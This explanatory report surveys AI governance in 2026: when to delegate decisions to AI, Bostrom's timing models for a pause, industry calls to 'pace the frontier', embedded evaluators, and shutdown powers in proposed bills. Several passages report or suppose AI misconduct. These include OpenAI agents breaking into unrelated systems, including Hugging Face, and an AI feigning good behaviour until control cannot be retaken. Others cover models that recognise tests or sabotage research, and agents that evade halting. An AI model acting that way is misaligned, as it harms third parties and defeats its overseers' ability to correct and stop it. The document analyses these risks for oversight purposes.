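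Another condition for handing over decisions is a good record on the same kind of work. If an AI makes 300 decisions about training runs without a serious error, the 3/n rule puts its error rate below about 1%. At a 1% error rate, an AI that makes 1,000 decisions in a single run could still make about ten serious errors. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) also warns that trends on short tasks may not predict what happens over longer periods. An AI that has managed hundreds of one-day experiments well has therefore earned more freedom with one-day experiments, but only a little more with a three-month run.

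Companies can test reversibility. Once every few months, staff could take a training run back from the AI without warning and manage it themselves for a week. If they can't, the company has already handed over more than it intended. Sahoo would go further and require people to deliberate over some major decisions even when AI would decide better, because they lose the ability if they never use it. Amodei has said something similar. 凤凰网科技's *谁说人类该向AI交权？* (2026), a Chinese report on his post, adds his point that people may want to keep doing some things themselves in order to understand and control what matters to them. But a slower decision in a hospital can mean more deaths, so it makes sense to reserve Sahoo's requirement for decisions about laws, armies and the next generation of AI.

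Anthropic said in early November that letting Claude build the next frontier model on its own would be unsafe without meaningful human oversight and understanding, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026). The same article reports that Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase by June. These facts are compatible, because people can delegate the labour of writing code and still oversee the work, but they may find it harder to understand a system as they write less of it. Anthropic could check by asking its researchers to predict, without AI help, how a change in training will alter the new model. If their predictions get worse from one generation to the next, they are losing that understanding, even if people still sign every approval form.

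Outsiders would need to see such results. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo, in its paper on handoff at frontier AI companies, asks for something similar, which is that companies tell the government how much of the work of building AI they have automated. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some figures of this kind, so a regular report is feasible now. It would be most useful if it separated the work AI does from the authority it has, and listed which decisions an AI can make without approval, how often people overruled it, and when people last did the job themselves.

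These tests can justify more delegation, one type of decision at a time, but not a handoff that people can't reverse. People must be able to end a test, so an AI that wanted lasting power would have every reason to behave well until they could no longer take back control.

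## Should development slow down once AGI exists?

Testing whether an AI deserves more trust takes time, and a company whose rivals are a few months behind has little of it, so a slowdown would help. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once it exists, they can run the AGI itself in a confined environment, look for conditions in which it misbehaves, change its training and test it again. The AGI can also do some of the research.

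In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) says he thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares slowing down to study their alignment with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that an extra year or two with the much more capable models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

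But a later pause also begins when the system is closer to being able to escape and thieves and governments have more reason to want it. Nick Bostrom has made the most detailed attempt to work out when to pause and for how long.

### Surgery or roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical revolution everyone now alive will die too, most within a few decades.

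Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" standpoint, which here means counting only what happens to people who already exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills those people, and the loss of all later generations does not make it worse. He does not present this as the whole of ethics, and leaves the alternative for another paper.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07%, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching gives the longer life expectancy if

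(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. At a risk of 95%, people could expect 70 years on average, although 19 times out of 20 they would all die at once.

The cut-off depends heavily on how much people would gain from superintelligence. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would fall to 33%. If people discount future years at 3% a year, as they do in several of Bostrom's later versions, his formulas give about 44% even with the full 1,400 years. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the cut-off would rise to 72%. All these figures are far above the 10% risk that some of his opponents consider wildly irresponsible.

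### When is another year worth it?

People can also launch later, after more safety work. Suppose that 1% of people die each year and that launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. Let V be the value of a successful launch to someone who lives to see it, and let q be the risk after one more year of work. Launching now is worth 0.80 × V to the average person. If everyone waits a year, 99% of them will still be alive, so waiting is worth 0.99 × (1 − q) × V. Waiting is better if

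0.99 × (1 − q) > 0.80

This requires q to be below 19.2%, so the risk has to fall by more than about 0.8 percentage points during the year. The calculation leaves out the value of the year itself, which is small compared with 1,400. More generally, if the risk today is p and a share d of people die during the year, the risk has to fall by more than d(1 − p) ÷ (1 − d).

The formula also shows why people of different ages might disagree about waiting. To be worthwhile for someone with a 10% chance of dying this year, the wait has to cut the risk by nearly nine percentage points, compared with 0.06 points for a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier.

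In his basic timing model, the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year. The table gives the best waiting time under his formula, assuming life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years and no discounting.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 3.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
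| 50% | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 18 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| **Risk left after any wait** | 32% | 9.8% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

The longest waits come when safety progress is neither fast nor very slow. When it is fast, people don't need to wait long, and when it is very slow, waiting often isn't worth it. The last row is the same for every starting risk because people stop waiting once further safety work no longer makes up for the deaths during the delay. With progress of 20% a year, they would launch with almost a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

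Bostrom's model greatly exaggerates how many people would die during a short pause, because it assumes a constant death rate when most people's risk of death is low now and will rise later. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he sets the rate at 2.5% a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. If 1% die each year, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a fifth annually is about seven years instead of three.

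Counting future generations changes the answer much more. Suppose everyone alive today counts for 1 unit and all future generations together for 9, and a delay doesn't stop future people from being born. A successful launch is then worth 10 units now and 9.99 after a year in which 1% of the living die. Waiting that year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 20% to below 19.92%, a fall of only 0.08 percentage points. For someone who cared only about future people, the deaths during the delay would not matter, and the main drawback of waiting would be the chance that some other catastrophe destroyed humanity first. If that chance were 0.1% a year, the threshold would again be about 0.08 points. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, from this standpoint, very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

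### Fast to AGI, then slow?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* divides safety progress into stages because it probably won't be steady. Progress is moderate before AGI. Once researchers have the real system, progress is very fast for weeks or months, then still fast for about a year. It then returns to roughly its earlier pace for several years, and finally becomes very slow. Under a wide range of assumptions, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years after AGI becomes possible. If people can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, it is often best to hurry there and then pause, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", partly because the most productive safety work comes after AGI.

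He also considers what happens if researchers can test the system. He assumes that its true risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and that a system with risk r fails each test with probability r. The expected risk starts at 50%. By Bayes' rule, it falls to about 20% after one passed test and about 12% after a second, even if nobody improves the system in between. So it is better to decide in advance how to respond to test results than to fix a launch date. But this assumes that dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones, which may not be true of a system that can recognise a test.

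The advice to pause after AGI is more convincing than the advice to hurry towards it. Suppose reaching AGI now carries a 40% risk, each further year of preparation cuts that risk by a tenth, and a pause after AGI halves the remaining risk. Hurrying and then pausing leaves a 20% risk, while arriving three years later and then pausing leaves 14.6%. With Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5%, the average person is slightly more likely to live to see a successful launch if people hurry (80.0% against 79.2%). With a rate of 1%, the average person's chance is higher if AGI arrives three years later (82.9% against 80.0%). If the pause never happens, the risk is 40% if people hurry and 29% if AGI arrives three years later.

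The ethical standpoint is the most obvious target for critics. Many living people want their children to have a future and humanity to continue after them. Bostrom considers family ties and thinks that concern for the young and concern for the old roughly cancel out, but this doesn't cover the wish for humanity to survive, which even someone with no children may hold strongly. A defender could point out that governments already spend far more on today's citizens than on distant generations, but few voters would accept a gamble with everyone's life to raise the average lifespan.

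Extinction is also the only risk in the model. Living 1,400 healthy years under a permanent dictatorship might be worse than living the 40 years people would otherwise have had.

A more practical difficulty is that no one can measure the starting risk or how fast it would fall. With a starting risk of 20%, it is best not to wait at all if the risk falls by 5% a year, but to wait more than three years if it falls by 20% a year. AI researchers have already reduced several known failures within hours, which suggests that progress is fast where a benchmark exists, but this is weak evidence of how fast the risk of a takeover would fall. During a short pause, people might at least learn whether safety work was still finding serious problems, and could then decide whether to extend the pause.

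Pausing is also risky, because a temporary pause could become permanent if the people who control the launch are always young and healthy enough to prefer another decade. Bostrom compares them with a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. He worries most about this when a single body has wide discretion over the launch date. Otherwise, competition would probably end the delay, though possibly too early.

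A pause may also fail to stop the work. Developers might move to less careful countries, or governments might exempt military projects, which get less outside scrutiny. Even if everyone obeyed, chips and algorithms could keep improving. At the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate, these improvements alone would multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year, so the first large training run after a two-year ban could use about twenty times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Bostrom lists many such dangers and doesn't claim that his models support any particular policy.

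### Should anyone build AGI at all?

*Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that developers should stop before AGI and avoid building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Its author, Anthony Aguirre, is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He thinks people can get most of what they want from tools that lack at least one of these properties, such as a brilliant program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, or a general chatbot that doesn't act on its own. He would limit computing power to keep developers from combining all three. By late 2026 the leading agents already had a good deal of each, so adopting his proposal now would mean restricting products that people use.

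Yudkowsky and Soares would go further. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, they propose that governments ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They seem to want superintelligence eventually, but only after a very long delay.

Stopping before AGI is built avoids several weaknesses of a later pause. A later pause requires someone to guard the finished system against theft and keep it from escaping. It also requires recognising the right moment to stop, which could be difficult when experts looking at the same scores can't agree whether AGI has arrived. Finally, it relies on restraint from a company or country that has just built AGI and would have more to gain from continuing than ever before.

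Stopping early would give up the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects, along with the medicine that AGI might deliver. Aguirre's tools could reduce the loss of medicine. Bostrom points out that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, even without AGI, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with fewer lives lost than in a ten-year wait now.

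Much of the disagreement is about facts. If the starting risk is 95% and safety work cuts it by only 1% a year, which is roughly how MIRI sees the problem, Bostrom's basic formula gives a wait of 31 years, even though it ignores future generations. But people would then launch with a 69% risk, which Yudkowsky and Soares would surely reject, so an ethical disagreement remains. Their position is strongest if studying an AGI would teach people little about how a superintelligence would behave.

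### Spending a lead

The leading company can slow down without a law or treaty and use its lead for safety work. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself when competitors catch up. A rival persuaded by strong evidence of danger might also agree to stop.

But leads are short. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If safety work cuts the risk by 20% a year, a company that uses a three-month lead for it lowers a 20% risk to 18.9%. If the burst of progress after AGI raises that rate to 90% a year, the same three months lower the risk to 11.2%. A company would therefore reduce risk much more by saving a small lead until then, but in a close race it may no longer have one.

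Anthropic began slowing its development in November 2026. It postponed pretraining of its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse. Constantin reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay helped the company put more people on security, and it found and fixed over 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

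Those repairs show that a company can use extra time productively. But the number of repairs doesn't show how many were serious, and securing computers doesn't make a model honest. The delay might also have little effect on the wider industry. The day before Anthropic announced the delay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a large gain in its Gemini models.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends staying near the front as a way to pull others towards better practices. He says that companies take more interest in a safety practice when recruits who turned them down say it attracted them to Anthropic. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that a company can still have some of this influence from behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that if Anthropic can raise standards from second place,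 it has less excuse for racing to be first. He also thinks even the best current standards are badly inadequate. Amodei's admission weakens the case for keeping a lead no matter what and strengthens the case for using it to slow down, since a company that falls back level with its rivals keeps some of its influence.

### The letter and the September call

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, their employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by SmarterX, a company that runs a podcast about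 AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted over 1,200 signatures a day later, and Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by early August.

The letter asked for the ability to slow down rather than an actual slowdown, which made it easier to sign, and both OpenAI and Anthropic backed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes OpenAI as writing that at some point AI might speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it. Mowshowitz argues that unless people prepare in advance, they will either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed even though they had some power to slow their own companies, which is evidence that even senior people at the companies felt unable to solve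 the problem alone.

On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the July attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

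He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, common safety standards and limits on pace among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He noted that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

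Dario Amodei's rivals quickly agreed that AI development should slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators access to OpenAI, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". The technology writer Michael Parekh also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia as a dissenter.

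Some critics doubted Amodei's motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was leading that competition and preparing to sell its shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should set its own pace. Karpf's objection is a good reason to give the decision to someone else, but it doesn't show that the present pace is safe.

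Others doubted that a slowdown would happen. When Anthropic called for a way to pause AI in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because Musk would never slow down. Three months later Musk endorsed one. But an endorsement is easy to give, and Musk may have had a commercial motive, since Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres. The six-week delay in November is better evidence against Giansiracusa's prediction, but it came from the company that had made the proposal.

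### What could a 90-day wait achieve?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei's outline for federal legislation published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. One of its five principles is a speed limit on self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, but The Straits Times reports that Anthropic adopted only 14, with the possibility of more later. According to Parekh, Anthropic's staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during that wait.

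Research would continue during the wait with the help of the older model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of w days therefore delays its successor by

w × (1 − 1/s)

When s is 2, a 14-day wait delays research by 7 days and a 90-day wait delays it by 45 days. When s is 10, the 90-day wait delays it by 81 days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI contributes little to research and more effect as the feedback loop gets stronger, which is sensible for a speed limit.

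The delays add up over several generations. Suppose that the first new model takes 12 months to build, that each model makes research twice as fast as the one before, and that every generation needs the same amount of work. The table shows when each model would be ready, in months from the start.

| Wait after each model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22.5 | 23.25 |
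| Two weeks | 12 | 18.25 | 21.5 | 23.25 | 24.25 |
| Three months | 12 | 19.5 | 24 | 27 | 28.5 |

A two-week wait delays the fifth model by a month, and a three-month wait delays it by more than five months. Without any wait, the formula would produce infinitely many generations in the first 24 months. Even a short wait prevents that, and some wait is unavoidable because no model can contribute to research the moment it exists.

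However, progress still speeds up in every row, and the three-month wait eventually stops giving people three months with each model. In the example, the third model is fast enough to build the fifth in six weeks, while the fourth is still waiting. A stronger rule would also stop a company from finishing the next model until evaluators had cleared the last one, or would limit the computing power it could use for research. SB 27, a bill introduced in California on 8 December, combines a cap on research computing with a wait. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think it could meaningfully slow AI development. They are not neutral, since they advised one of the bill's co-sponsors.

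The wait would be most useful for finding problems before a model can pass them on. If a model has learned to sabotage research or hide its aims, its developers could find out before it writes training exercises for its successor. Safety researchers would also have the new model's help for up to three months while capabilities researchers had to use the old one. But two weeks is very short to find such problems. Apollo planned four months for its investigation inside OpenAI, so even 90 days would cover only part of a similar one. A 90-day wait could cover much of the burst of safety progress that Bostrom describes after a new system arrives, while 14 days might cover barely the start.

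Companies could also get around a badly written rule by releasing many small upgrades, none "significantly more capable" than the last, or by describing capabilities research as safety work. Inspectors would have to see what the model was doing during the wait and add up its improvements since the previous wait.

Other countries might not wait at all. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. In the example, a three-month wait leads to a delay of more than five months by the fifth model. If only American companies waited, that delay would use up nearly all of a six-month lead.

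## What can laws, regulators and companies do?

A mandatory wait between models works only if someone can see whether a company is waiting and stop it if it isn't. By December 2026, outside evaluators could see part of what happened inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they could not stop either company, and Congress had given no agency clear power to do so.

People outside an AI company can demand information from it, refuse it permission to train or release a model, limit its computing power, or make it pay for the harm it causes. New models arrive every few months, so it matters how quickly each method works.

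| Means | Who holds it in December 2026 | How fast it works | Needed before AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The companies and the evaluators they invite in | Weeks | Yes, because nobody can reconstruct records that a company never kept |
| Permission | Mostly the companies, though the US government has used export controls | Days under an existing power, years if it takes a new law | Yes, because a law can take longer to pass than a model takes to build |
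| Computing power | Owners of data centres, chip makers, and governments that control chip exports | Perhaps hours once the controls exist, years to install them | The controls, yes, but the decision to use them can wait |
| Liability | Courts, and people who have suffered harm | Years | The rule, yes, because new rules rarely apply to past conduct |

### What companies could report

Outsiders can't judge whether AI research is going too fast without knowing how much of it AI already does. In their September paper for GovAI, Alan Chan and colleagues say governments should require companies to report four indicators. Each could take several forms:

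- **The extent of automation.** A company could separate the work that AI does under close supervision from the work it does almost alone.
- **The pace of progress.** It could publish both its pretraining loss and its scores on a fixed set of tests, since each misses something.
- **The allocation of research spending.** This would show whether safety gets 0.1% of the computing power or 25%.
- **The use of AI in high-stakes research decisions.** For example, can an AI start a large training run, or choose its successor's training data, without approval?

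The reports would have to be frequent. If AI's share of Anthropic's research, 26% in August, kept rising along an S-shaped curve at the pace of the previous five months, it would reach about 75% three months later. A government that received quarterly reports would see the share jump from 26% to about 75% between one report and the next. Monthly reports would also show the share at about 42% and 59%.

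The wording of companies' public reports also matters. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's reading of the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it made an uncertain estimate sound safely below a threshold. Requiring companies to publish the estimate and its range would prevent this.

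*Who Can Say No?*, an October paper on control of AI companies by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), proposes a simpler pair of figures, the time to build a system and the time to check it. Suppose a proper check takes four months, the length of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, and successive models take 12, 6 and 3 months to build. Evaluators would finish checking the first model before the second was ready, but they would still be checking the second when the third was ready. Anyone who followed the two figures would see this delay coming a generation ahead.

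### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies choose their own definitions, so someone has to check their figures against the underlying records. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with almost as much access as an employee. Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his September plan because they would let others verify any promise to slow down. He cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

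Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising embedded evaluations around specific safety claims. The developer might claim, for example, that training never rewarded a model for subverting its controls. The evaluators then look for evidence that would verify or falsify the claim, and publish what they find. Apollo warns that this arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

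Anthropic started first. In October it gave six METR staff company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, though it can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It adds that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

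METR published its first report under this arrangement on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, which is fast enough to be useful even when models arrive every few months. But the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a long note on redactions. Although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the removals and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

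Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. A detailed account of how AI speeds up its research would help its rivals speed up theirs, which would defeat the purpose of the exercise. But without the redacted evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgment, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic. Most of the details come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the companies' and assessors' statements, and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

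| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and research, with employee-like access | Its assessments, with no company veto | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, including the questions it could not answer | OpenAI can redact evidence and has to confirm what staff say |
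| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Findings, after redaction | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | Findings about released models only | OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Lessons, as the work progresses | It writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

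According to EconoTimes, Apollo's research chief, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was confining the pilot to "one part of one model's training", and Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

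The rules for conversations are stricter still. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an employee who is not on a pre-approved list can approach Apollo's staff, but OpenAI has to be brought in before they discuss anything of substance. This would discourage an employee who had noticed a problem and feared for their job. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

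OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is reasonable for a first trial, but Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and Transluce says it doesn't have it. Mowshowitz seems right that the assessors are good choices and the work is valuable, and also that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

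The two companies' arrangements differ most in how far an evaluator can investigate an unexpected result. At Anthropic, METR can look for the explanation in other parts of the company. At OpenAI, Transluce would have to ask for more access, and OpenAI would decide, although Transluce can publish what it requested and what the company declined. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a model is deceptive if the company is about to use that model to train the next one.

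The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying of Transluce's terms. If AI research accelerates, the most capable systems will be used only inside the company for months, and Apollo Research points out that some of the most severe risks may arise during that period. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than nothing, but the public and the government would see the evidence only after the model's release.

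### A pledge and an order

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. During 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly entered outside computer systems without permission, and in some cases outsiders noticed before the company did. The White House responded with a pledge. On 29 September, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment over lunch with President Trump, as Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounts. It encourages companies to:

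- put internal controls on training;
- designate a team to prevent unintended intrusions;
- hire an outside auditor, who reports to an independent committee.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta explained that the committee is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks the pledge. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" without saying what they would be.

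The pledge probably had some effect. Anthropic mentioned it when announcing METR's access, and OpenAI presented its four assessors as a way of keeping it. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention the stronger promise Altman had made two weeks before the lunch. A company can choose which of two conflicting promises to keep if there is no penalty for breaking either.

Three months earlier, the government had shown that it could act quickly. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez (2026) reports in *The Law of Stop* that the government cited a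 demonstrated way around the safeguards, but disclosed no specific national-security finding and never published the order. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the bypass.

The government could take a model off the market within days, but it relied on export controls to do so. An executive order signed a week earlier had stated that it did not authorise mandatory approval of new models. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June export-control order restricted who could use two finished models but did not stop companies from training new ones.

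### The bills

*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, compares three proposals from members of Congress. None had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table also includes the White House pledge and the outline that Dario Amodei published in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

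| Proposal | Power to block | Inspection | Status and start |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Evaluations under the new regulator | Revised proposal, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | An advanced model needs approval before release | Evaluations under the new regulator | Proposal, not law |
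| SAFE AI Act | The government can block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft with one Republican backer; most measures start after 18 months |
| Amodei's outline | The government can block risky training | Outside testing and evaluators inside companies | Published 30 November; not a bill |
| White House pledge | None | An auditor who reports to the company's board | Signed 29 September; voluntary |

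Requiring approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would, protects the public from dangerous products. But it comes late for automated AI research, because a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing either. The power to block training in Amodei's outline and the limits on growth in the SAFE AI draft would apply earlier, while AI is being used to develop better AI. On this point, Amodei's outline is more ambitious than the MONITOR Act, though many people would call the bill stricter.

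The SAFE AI draft would grant the widest powers, but it also has the most obvious timing problem. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, most of its measures would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Congress could instead bring the duty to report and a narrow emergency power to stop an experiment into force within weeks, and leave the detailed standards until the regulator has had time to hire people and write rules.

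The burden of proof may matter more than any of these powers. An Anthropic bill that leaked in October would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under an approval system, the developer would have to satisfy the regulator first. The two systems reach the same decision when the evidence is clear, but when it is ambiguous, only the approval system holds the model back. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that the evidence will often be ambiguous, even for experts with excellent access.

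### Shutting down an experiment

A large training run needs thousands of chips, so whoever controls the data centre can end it. Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to constrain an intelligence explosion before it gets out of control. GovAI's summary of their paper lists safety requirements for continued development, a speed limit on capabilities growth, monitoring of high-stakes experiments, and the option to shut those experiments down.

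A wait between models limits how often a company can move to a new one, whereas a speed limit on capabilities would restrict how much more capable each new model could be. To enforce that limit, a regulator would have to measure capability. If the regulator measured only pretraining loss, a company could improve its models through reinforcement learning instead, so it would need several measures and would have to treat a large rise in any of them as a large rise in capability.

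The option to shut down an experiment is more useful in an emergency. To make it work, a government would have to settle several things in advance:

1. Which experiments must a company announce? A run in which AI systems design and train their successor with little supervision would be an obvious candidate.
2. Who watches the experiment, and what can they see?
3. What evidence justifies a stop, and who can order it?
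4. How does anyone confirm that every copy of the system has stopped?
5. What records must the company preserve, and when can it start again?

Existing law has few rules for stopping an AI system. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in Congress in July. Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when.

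The main obstacle to stopping a harmful AI system might be technical rather than legal. Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, and kept 1,213 of them. In about 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. People mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority to stop informational, economic and societal harms, and the technical ability to stop physical harms and AI agents. The 80% figure may be too high for AI failures in general, because a problem that somebody stops quickly is less likely to become a reported incident. The finding about agents is still a useful warning, because an official could have a valid order and no way to carry it out if the agents were running on computers in several places or working around the attempt to halt them.

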